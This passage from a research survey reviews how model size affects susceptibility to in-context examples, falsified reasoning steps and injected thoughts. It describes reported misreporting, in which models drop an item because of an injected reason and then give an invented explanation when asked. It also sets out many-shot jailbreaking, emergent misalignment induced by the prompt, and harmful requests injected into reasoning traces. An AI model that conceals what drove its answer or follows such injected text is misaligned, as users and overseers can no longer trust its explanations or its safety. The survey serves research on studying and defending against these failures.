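Tests with wrong labels provide evidence that examples influence larger models more. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 16 labelled examples for each of two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and swapped a growing share of the labels. They still scored the test questions against the correct answers, so a model's accuracy stays above 50% if it ignores the swapped labels and falls below 50% if it adopts them.

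When every label in the examples was swapped, small models' accuracy changed little and mostly stayed at or above chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it usually followed the swapped labels. PaLM offers a cleaner comparison because its 8B, 62B and 540B versions had the same training data, and its ability to adopt swapped labels also appeared as size increased. But GPT-3 never fell clearly below chance, even at 175 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't produce the effect.

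Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to learn the rule from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

Two later papers support parts of this. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found, in base and chat models, that swapped labels affect larger models more. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none of the models learned to use the reversed meanings correctly.

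Post-training weakened the effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell clearly below chance, while plain PaLM went as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM was also better at learning the meaningless labels. Instruction tuning had made it both better at using examples and more reliant on what words normally mean. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found something similar with statements that contradict what a model has memorized. Base models mostly followed the prompt at least as much as their instruction-tuned versions did, although Qwen3-8B was an exception.

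These results seem to conflict with Redefine, where larger models kept the usual value of π. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. Redefine supplies a single sentence, while Jerry Wei and colleagues supply 32 consistent examples. If larger models have a stronger prior and also gain more from each piece of evidence, as in the earlier calculation, they should be less likely to follow a single sentence but switch sooner when given many examples.

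Newer work found similar errors with memorized knowledge. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) gave well-known physical constants and units new values, and found that larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. *Code over Words* (2026) gave Llama 3 models game rules that contradict the ordinary meanings of words. The 70B model stuck to the ordinary meanings more than the 8B model did, scoring −0.18 on a scale where negative values indicate sticking to them. When the same rules appeared as assignments in program code, the familiar meanings no longer interfered, and the 70B model scored +0.29, following its prompt more closely than the smaller model.

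### Hundreds of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied what happens when an attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which the assistant answers harmful requests. With 5 such exchanges, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 in their tests of harmful requests. With 256, it worked consistently. For n exchanges, they fitted

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

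The left side measures how improbable a harmful answer is under the model, on average, and α measures how quickly that improbability falls as exchanges are added.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, α was larger for larger models, so the attacker needed fewer exchanges to reach a given probability. Suppose that K is zero and C is the same for two models, and that the attacker wants to reduce the left side to an eighth of its value with one exchange. With an α of 0.5 this takes 64 exchanges, and with 0.75 it takes 16. (These values of α are only for illustration.)

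This is the best evidence so far for the argument about better predictors. The models all came from one family, had all gone through reinforcement learning, and were given the same kind of inserted text. Supervised and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but did not reduce α. In the terms of the earlier argument, post-training changed the prior and left the effect of each example about the same. Larger models also learned faster from harmless examples, so the trend reflects a general ability that developers want to keep. However, the evidence comes only from 2023 models by one developer, Anthropic, which did not disclose their sizes.

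The examples also had to be varied. Exchanges from one category of harm did not produce harmful answers in a different category, but exchanges from a mixture of other categories did. This would be expected if the model infers what kind of assistant it is continuing, since it could infer from a single category that the assistant gives harmful answers only in that category, and from a mixture that the assistant will answer anything.

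### Bad advice that spreads to other questions

A model that learns one kind of bad behavior sometimes starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues (2025) later produced it using only examples in the prompt. They attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

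Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how the presentation of harmful examples in a prompt affects a model's answers. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports before 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. When the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's earlier answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher than when it presented the same words as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. But when the prompt asked Gemini to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68%.

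Even a susceptible model therefore follows harmful text in the prefix only if the prompt presents that text as behavior to continue. The source of the text also affected Grok 4.1's answers. When asked to continue in the same style, it gave misaligned answers 35% of the time if the financial advice was in the assistant's earlier turns, and less than 2% of the time if the advice came from a software tool.

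Capability doesn't explain which models are susceptible. Liu and colleagues found clear effects in Gemini and Grok, a weaker one in Kimi K2.5 (only with examples of false beliefs), and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several of these were among the strongest models of their time, so differences in post-training are the more likely cause, though the experiment did not isolate them. Within Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, then weakened as the model refused more often. If the examples simply accumulated as evidence, the effect would have kept growing. Perhaps the model detects a problem more easily after a long series of reckless answers.

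### Errors that grow with longer reasoning

Inverse scaling can also appear when a model writes more. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks. Small models beat large ones on 7.7% of the problems, and limiting answer length reversed the order. Gema and colleagues studied the length of the reasoning trace. If longer traces do harm, it may be because the model becomes bound by its own earlier text, but only some of their results fit this explanation.

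In one task, models must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statistics or program code. With the statistics, models were almost always right when they reasoned little or not at all. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. The reasoning traces show models considering the simple answer and then returning to the irrelevant material. The misleading text came from the prompt, and the reasoning gave it more chances to affect the answer. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases in the same position reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points, probably because they don't look like part of a counting problem.

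Another version words a trivial question like a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox. The models recognized the puzzle and applied its complicated solution from memory. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more distracting sentences, which made the puzzle harder to recognize.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Claude Opus 4 at first relied mostly on hours of study, which is the best predictor. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Nothing in the prompt suggested this, so the error developed in the model's own reasoning trace. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely prevented it.

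On logic puzzles, the longest traces contained many abandoned hypotheses and repeated doubts about correct deductions. If anything, a model that keeps revisiting what it has already established is too little bound by its own text.

It is also unclear how often length causes the errors. Gema and colleagues either asked for a certain amount of reasoning or sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the ranked samples, a trace may be long because the reasoning had already gone wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this hypothesis from earlier work, in which short traces start on the right path and long ones follow a flawed start that the model struggles to recover from. The results on logic puzzles fit this hypothesis, since Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and o4-mini did worse on their longer traces in the ranked samples but improved when the prompt asked for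 more reasoning.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives the clearest case of a model being swayed by its own earlier text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, asked for a date it could not recall, began with "maybe in 2005" and later wrote that it was fairly sure. With more reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier in the trace and were repeated more often, frequently with invented supporting details. The repetition doesn't prove that the first guess caused the final answer, since the model might have answered 2005 whatever it had written before. Testing this requires changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Experiments of that kind have also found inverse scaling, both in how much models depend on written steps and in how well they recover from injected thoughts.

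## How much the answer depends on the reasoning steps already written

Tests that remove or alter a model's written reasoning have given seemingly opposite results on whether larger models depend on it more. In experiments from 2023, larger models depended on it less, but in a more controlled experiment from October 2026, they followed a falsified step almost every time. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate whether a model needs the steps to reach its answer from whether a wrong step changes that answer.

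### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning for each question. The researchers then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer, to see how early the answer stopped changing. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. When the reasoning contained 20% in place of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

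On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions without any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which took less computation than their earlier tests. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On six tasks, it also changed the 13B model's answers more often than those of any smaller model, probably because the smaller models gained little from reasoning. They then tested the models on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. Answers with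 and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and for easier sums.

The size comparison used no false steps, so it measured only whether a model needed its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues justify this measure, which takes less compute, by noting that it ranks the eight tasks in much the same order as their other tests, but that is evidence about differences between tasks, not between model sizes.

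High accuracy can also produce this pattern without any change in how a model uses its reasoning. If a model answers 96% of questions correctly with reasoning and 96% without it, it must be right both times on at least 92% of them, so its answer can change on at most 8%.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. They point out that a weak model may give the same answer twice simply because it favors one letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the options and calculated

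normalized score = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) / (share of letters that match before and after shuffling).

For example, a model that always picks A has a score of 1/1 = 1. A strong model might give the same answer 90% of the time but pick the same letter after only 25% of shuffles, because it follows the content. Its score would be 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Higher scores mean less dependence on the reasoning.

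After this correction, the smallest models no longer looked independent of their reasoning. In the Llama 2 family, however, larger models depended on it less with or without the correction. The normalized score also correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction), and Bentham and colleagues conclude that the score may measure little beyond accuracy. Part of that correlation comes from the formula, because the denominator falls as a model responds more to the content of the options. Their objection still applies to any test that only compares answers with and without reasoning.

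### Falsifying one step

Xin avoids these difficulties with a task that models mostly can't do without writing the steps, and for which a program can calculate every correct step. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model gets a list of 2 to 24 swaps. It must write the contents of all four boxes after each swap, in the format shown in three worked examples. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4% of the time. When Xin asked for only the final arrangement, even the models that were good at the task scored no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

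Suppose the boxes start as A B C D and the first step swaps boxes 1 and 2. The correct line is B A C D, and Xin replaces it with another valid arrangement, such as C A B D. The next step swaps boxes 3 and 4. A model that follows the false line writes C A D B, while one that corrects it writes B A D C.

Xin ran 1,800 such problems on each of 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the post-trained Qwen3 models. Its second column gives the share of unedited runs that were correct up to the position of the edit, and the others show what happened after the edit.

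| Qwen3 model | Correct without edit | Follows edit | Repairs it | Other wrong result | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 1.7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 4B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 8B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the base versions of the same models, the follows-edit rate went from 0.16 to 0.97. It also rose with size in Gemma 3 (0.27, 0.85 and 0.98 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) and in Llama 3 (0.07, 0.29 and 0.73 at 1, 3 and 8 billion). Models of different sizes but similar skill had similar rates, and across all 25 models the correlation between follows-edit rate and step accuracy was 0.99. No model repaired the false line in more than 6% of runs.

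The small models had low rates mostly because they lost track of the boxes and wrote something that fitted neither the false line nor the true one. Among the runs that either followed the false line or repaired it, the two 0.6B models followed it in roughly 80% and 85%, and the 14B models in nearly all. By this count, the preference for following a false line rises only a little with size. The steep rise in the table comes mainly from larger models being better at carrying the false line forward correctly.

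Xin tried to remove the effect of skill by counting only problems on which the model's own unedited steps were correct up to the position of the edit. Among the 12 models that managed this at least half the time, the follows-edit rate still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). But this control covers only the steps before the edit, and following the edit also requires getting every later step right. A model that gets 95% of steps right would complete 20 more steps without error 36% of the time, while one that gets 99% right would do so 82% of the time. So skill probably still explains some of the trend.

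Post-training made little difference in Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, where the base and post-trained versions differed by less than 0.03 on the problems they had tracked correctly. At 1.7 billion the gap was 0.28, but the post-trained version was also much better at the task. Xin's comparison doesn't support Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that base models might follow mistakes more readily because their training rewards plausible continuations. However, Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the result may not apply to models that write long reasoning traces.

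Xin argues that a model could repair the false line only by silently redoing every swap from the start. This seems too strong, because the line before the edit still shows the correct arrangement, so redoing one swap would be enough. The format may be a bigger obstacle, since the worked examples contain only swaps and arrangements, and a model that imitates them has no place to write that a line was wrong.

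### Errors that larger models correct

In ordinary word problems, larger models recover from wrong steps far more often than small ones. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a school arithmetic problem and had them finish it. In one version, the partial solution contained an equation with a wrong result. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for seven of the models.

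| Model | Correct start | Start with a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points between the strongest models mean little. Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a trend line through all 13 models, but they had to guess the sizes of the closed ones. The trend is clear enough from the open models alone.

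In one problem, the partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini halved the 54, as the problem required, and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the partial solution contained the error 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the result as 33 and wrote that the 89 was a typo. A simple program had generated the errors, and some, such as the 89, were easy to spot, whereas Xin's false arrangements look just like true ones.

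The loss also depended on the kind of error. Models lost an average of 18 percentage points when the partial solution contained a false equation, and 9 when it changed units partway through, for instance from minutes to seconds. Even GPT-5.2 lost 8 points from the unit change, although some questions did not specify the unit of the answer. When the partial solution kept the correct equation and added that the problem's author believed a false one, the average loss was only 3 points.

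Both Xin's experiment and this one tested Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma followed the false line more often in the box task (0.85 against 0.73) and lost more accuracy on the word problems. The two measures therefore agree about which model is more bound by a false step, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. The results diverge for larger models. Xin's largest had 14 billion parameters, while most of the models that false equations hardly affected are probably much larger.

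Xin's explanation is that a wrong equation in a word problem usually contradicts facts that are still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate the result. Two other differences probably contribute. The models in the word-problem test could write at any length, and they were told to complete someone else's partial solution. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could attribute the error to "the partial solution" without contradicting itself.

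Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered models' own reasoning traces in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, which helps separate these explanations. They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition, another model added a faulty step at one of five points in the trace, and the reasoning model then generated eight separate continuations. Most models usually still reached the right answer, and larger ones did so more reliably. Faults near the start did more harm than faults near the end.

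Models can therefore recover even when the false step is in their own trace, provided that they have room to continue reasoning. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the trace without changing its meaning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. But the researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so the problems were easy for the larger models. This may partly explain why the larger models recovered better.

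A false final answer also influences larger models less. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models solutions in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

Garcia mainly warns that a test that appears to show which reasoning steps matter may show only where the answer is written. When he corrupted the last third of a solution, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell by 76 percentage points. When he deleted the line that states the answer before applying the same corruption, accuracy fell by only 4 points. This confound doesn't affect Xin's experiment, because the inserted text always stops before the answer line.

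### When the model can do without the steps

Xin proposes that dependence on the written steps rises with capability when a model needs those steps to find the answer, and falls when it can find the answer without them. This would reconcile the box task results with the earlier results on multiple-choice questions. If the proposal is right, dependence should vary with a problem's difficulty as well as the model's size, because a problem that one model has to work through may be trivial for another.

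*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this by measuring how early in a model's reasoning its final answer can be detected. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations partway through the reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, and had a second language model look for an answer in the visible text.

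On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from near the start, well before the visible text indicated them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the second model improved as the trace grew longer. The gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b.

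They repeated the MMLU test on smaller models and found that they could detect the answer earlier in larger ones. This fits the prediction, but the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so the trend depends mostly on the smallest model and the largest. The largest also differed in more than size, since it was DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, and the others were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on its output. Nobody falsified a reasoning step, so the experiment can't show whether a model that already has an answer would keep it after reading a wrong step.

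In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did alter the text, cutting each reasoning trace after every sentence and forcing an answer. They excluded problems that a model could solve without reasoning. They call the sentence that most raised the model's confidence in its answer the commitment boundary. After this sentence, the answer rarely changed, although the model often went on checking and expressing doubt.

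They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces on hard competition problems. The model kept its original answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer 27% and 72% of the time, respectively. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model still had the intact reasoning from before the boundary in the second case. Still, the results show that the answer depends more on some parts of a trace than others, even on a problem where the model needs to reason.

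The position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Google's Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues tested only one model from each family, so these figures don't show how model size affects the position. Comparing families is also risky, because a false sentence inserted halfway through the trace would typically come after the boundary in Gemma 4 but might come before it in gpt-oss-20b.

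In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined size and reasoning mode together. After every step of a solution, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it got the right answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. An earlier remark in almost the same words had no effect.

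Most of the benefit of size came from problems on which the model was likely to succeed from the first step. Across solutions to 180 math problems, the share in which the model's chance of success stayed above 50% throughout rose from 25% for Qwen3 1.7B to 39% for Qwen3 8B. On a smaller set of problems, turning on thinking mode in the 1.7B model raised that share from 24% to 61%. Decisive steps were rarer on easier problems.

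A high chance of success at the start shows that a model can reliably produce the steps it needs, but it may still be unable to solve the problem without writing them. Du and colleagues describe problems with a high starting chance of success as effectively solved before the response begins, but in their test the model still wrote out its reasoning after every interruption. Qwen3 14B solves the box task almost every time if it writes the steps, and does no better than guessing if it doesn't. Under Du and colleagues' measure, its chance of success with written steps would be close to 100% throughout, and no single step would appear to matter.

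Xin's published totals are evidence against the proposed reconciliation, that being able to do without the steps frees a model from them. The post-trained Qwen3 14B solved 58% of the two-swap problems without writing any steps. Yet across all 1,800 problems, it failed to follow the false line only about seven or eight times. Even if all of those failures were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the false line on at least 97% of that group.

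So the reconciliation explains the results from removing reasoning better than the results from inserting false steps. Larger models can answer more questions without reasoning, so removing it changes fewer of their answers. To recover from a false step, a model also has to go back to the problem and recalculate, which it may not do even if it can answer without help. Models with room to check their work often recalculate, while models in Xin's strict format almost never did. To separate the two explanations, someone could insert the same false lines into short and long box problems, once in the strict format and once with thinking mode on.

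### A decision written into the reasoning

All of these experiments had a correct answer for the model to return to. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions of taste, such as a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which the models almost always named one particular item, such as Albert Einstein for the request about scientists. They then used a thought injection to tell the model to leave that item out.

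Half of the injections gave a plausible-sounding reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The other half gave an absurdly hostile one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. After each list, the researchers asked why the model hadn't mentioned Einstein. The table shows, in percentages, how often Einstein appeared in the list and how often the model gave the injected reason when asked.

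| Model | Listed, no injection | Listed, hostile reason | Listed, plausible reason | Admitted hostile reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The injections made the item 56 to 93 percentage points less common, with no clear trend by model size. They had the least effect on DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the three models, but it comes from a different developer than the other two. Within the Qwen3 family, the hostile reason affected the larger model as much as the smaller one, and the plausible reason affected it somewhat more. Comparing two sizes provides only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a roughly thirtyfold increase in parameters makes a model less bound by an injected decision.

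This result also differs in kind from the others because an injection such as "NO Einstein" states a decision that the model only has to act on. No calculation could show the decision to be wrong, so better arithmetic or factual knowledge would not help a model resist it. The model's tendency to reject hostile reasoning as out of character might help, but the two Qwen3 models mostly obeyed the hostile reason too, and DeepSeek-R1 obeyed it more often than the plausible reason.

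In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put an injection about Abraham Lincoln in three places, and the model described it differently in each. The model treated it as a request from the user when it was in the user's message, and as something the assistant's reasoning mentioned when it was in the system prompt. When the injection was inside the reasoning trace, the model wrote that it should avoid Lincoln, as if the decision were its own. This supports the idea that models correct errors in a "partial solution" more readily because the text clearly comes from someone else. A later section covers whether models can recognize inserted reasoning when asked.

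When asked about the missing item, models usually invented a reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be slightly too low, because the researchers apparently asked the question even after runs in which the model had listed the item. The standard was also strict, since a reply counted only if the model gave the injected reason and presented it as its own. Even so, the larger Qwen3 model admitted the injected reason much more often than the smaller one, though it followed it about as often.

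Across a wider range of models, size is a poor predictor of such acknowledgments. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put hints in the questions given to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 40% and 90% of the time, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than parameter count did. By a simple keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the visible answers, so reading the trace gives a better chance of finding out what influenced an answer than reading the answer alone.

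## Recovering from an irrelevant or wrong start to the reasoning

The experiments with false steps left most of the reasoning intact, so the model still had correct work on the right problem. Recovery is harder when the trace goes wrong from the start, for instance when it opens with a paragraph about photosynthesis and the question is about a polynomial. In 2025, two research groups reported that larger or stronger models were sometimes worse at recovering from such passages, and in 2026 a third reported that larger models were better. Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers put the passage in the trace, and some from how developers trained the models.

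### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) injected four kinds of passage into models' reasoning.

| Kind | What the passage contains | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler about thinking step by step, with no content | Wrote 15 passages by hand |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about a completely different question | Took models' traces from other questions |
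| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) instead of p(8) | Had OpenAI's o4-mini alter each question, then collected models' traces |
| Incorrect | Reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer | Sampled traces from an error-prone 1.5-billion-parameter model |

They also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting passages to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length. The 2,064 questions came from two competition math benchmarks, two science benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

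The main models were DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by *distillation*, which here meant training them on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The 8B and 70B models are built on Meta's Llama and the others on Alibaba's Qwen, so the series is not strictly one family. For some tests, Yang and colleagues added two other families with models of about 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters: s1.1, whose makers fine-tuned it to write reasoning traces, and EXAONE Deep, which LG trained with reinforcement learning.

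With no injection, every R1-Distill model averaged above 70%, and larger models did better. Injecting any of the four kinds of passage lowered the scores, in the worst case by 92% of the original accuracy. Most surprisingly, after the short irrelevant passages (those cut to 10%), the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The gap in recoverability would be even wider, because the larger model normally solves more problems.

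Larger models also did no better, and often did worse, in the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families. The s1.1 models had much the same fine-tuning at each size, so a change of training method probably does not explain the result there. The trend weakened with longer passages and disappeared with complete irrelevant traces, because the small models then failed about as often as the large ones.

### Recognizing a bad thought without leaving it

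Yang and colleagues also asked the R1-Distill models directly whether a passage was unhelpful. For an irrelevant passage, the model had to say whether the reasoning had solved the given question or a different one. Larger models answered more accurately, and the largest were almost perfect on irrelevant passages. The models that were best at identifying irrelevant passages were also the worst at recovering from short ones.

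But all the models were bad at identifying incorrect passages. They were much better at confirming correct reasoning, so they may lean towards approving any reasoning about the right question. Newer reasoning models find errors more reliably. Von Recum and colleagues tested several on locating the first wrong step in someone else's reasoning. On multistep arithmetic, OpenAI's o3 scored 91.0% and GPT-4 scored 44.0%. Larger models didn't always do better here either. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 91.4%, while the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 78.3%.

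The two tasks differ in difficulty and also in how they present the passage. The instructions in the identification test suggest that something may be wrong with the passage. In the recovery test, the passage is part of the model's own reasoning, and nothing prompts the model to compare it with the question.

Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model after short irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model detected partway through the trace that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the right question only in the visible reply, and in the other 5 it got the answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, it continued the inserted line of thought. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the failures, but checked only whether its current reasoning was coherent, not whether it addressed the user's question.

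Instructing the model to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts had little effect, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted passage worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages and by 2 to 13 points after the others. But even with this cue, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy on those first two kinds of passage, and larger models were still no better than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages.

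Von Recum and colleagues tried a similar cue, the word "Wait", on logic problems and found almost the reverse. It raised recovery by 20.5 points when a passage about an unrelated topic came a tenth of the way into the trace, but by less than 1 point after a wrong step. The wrong material differed between the two experiments. Yang and colleagues' incorrect passages were complete traces that had already reached an answer, so a model that did not reopen the question could do little except repeat that answer. Von Recum and colleagues added one wrong step to an otherwise sound trace, and most models corrected it without any cue.

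### The same injection with a harmful request

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment as a safety test. The user asked a harmless question, and the inserted thought contained one of 200 harmful requests and text encouraging the model to answer it. They averaged the results over ten versions of the encouraging text. In all three families, the smallest model gave harmful answers least often and was the most likely to ignore the insertion and answer the harmless question.

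The trend reversed for the R1-Distill models when the same attack was in the user's message, with larger models resisting it better. The request and the encouragement were almost the same in both cases, so a general difference in willingness to help with harmful requests can't explain the two trends. A likely explanation is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse requests from users, and that larger models learn this better without learning to refuse something in their own reasoning. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

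*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a training method that targets this gap. During reinforcement learning, the researchers started some traces with unsafe reasoning about harmful requests, and others with reasoning for refusing harmless ones. The model got a high reward only if it overrode the start it was given. Training made it safer both with and without inserted reasoning. Because the training included unnecessary refusals, the model could not succeed just by refusing more often.

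### Recovery and guidance in fifteen models

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, studied whether several models could work on the same reasoning trace. This requires a model to abandon a bad passage and use a good one, so they tested both abilities in 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

To test recoverability, Li and Goyal took a trace in which a model had solved a problem, cut it off, and inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. They made the cut at the start of the trace or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of it. The main math results use 200 problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, so a failure to recover is unlikely to mean that the problem was too hard. The inserted text differed between models, but scores changed little when they used distractions from other models instead.

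The table shows 12 of the models, with all figures in percent. The last column comes from a variant in which Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning.

| Model | Math benchmarks | Recovers, average | Recovers, passage at start | Recovers, passage at 60% | Recovers, passage at start but first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 |
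| R1-Qwen 7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 68.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
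| QwQ 32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 88.5 | 64.5 |
| LIMO 32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| AM-Thinking 32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 41.0 | 55.0 |

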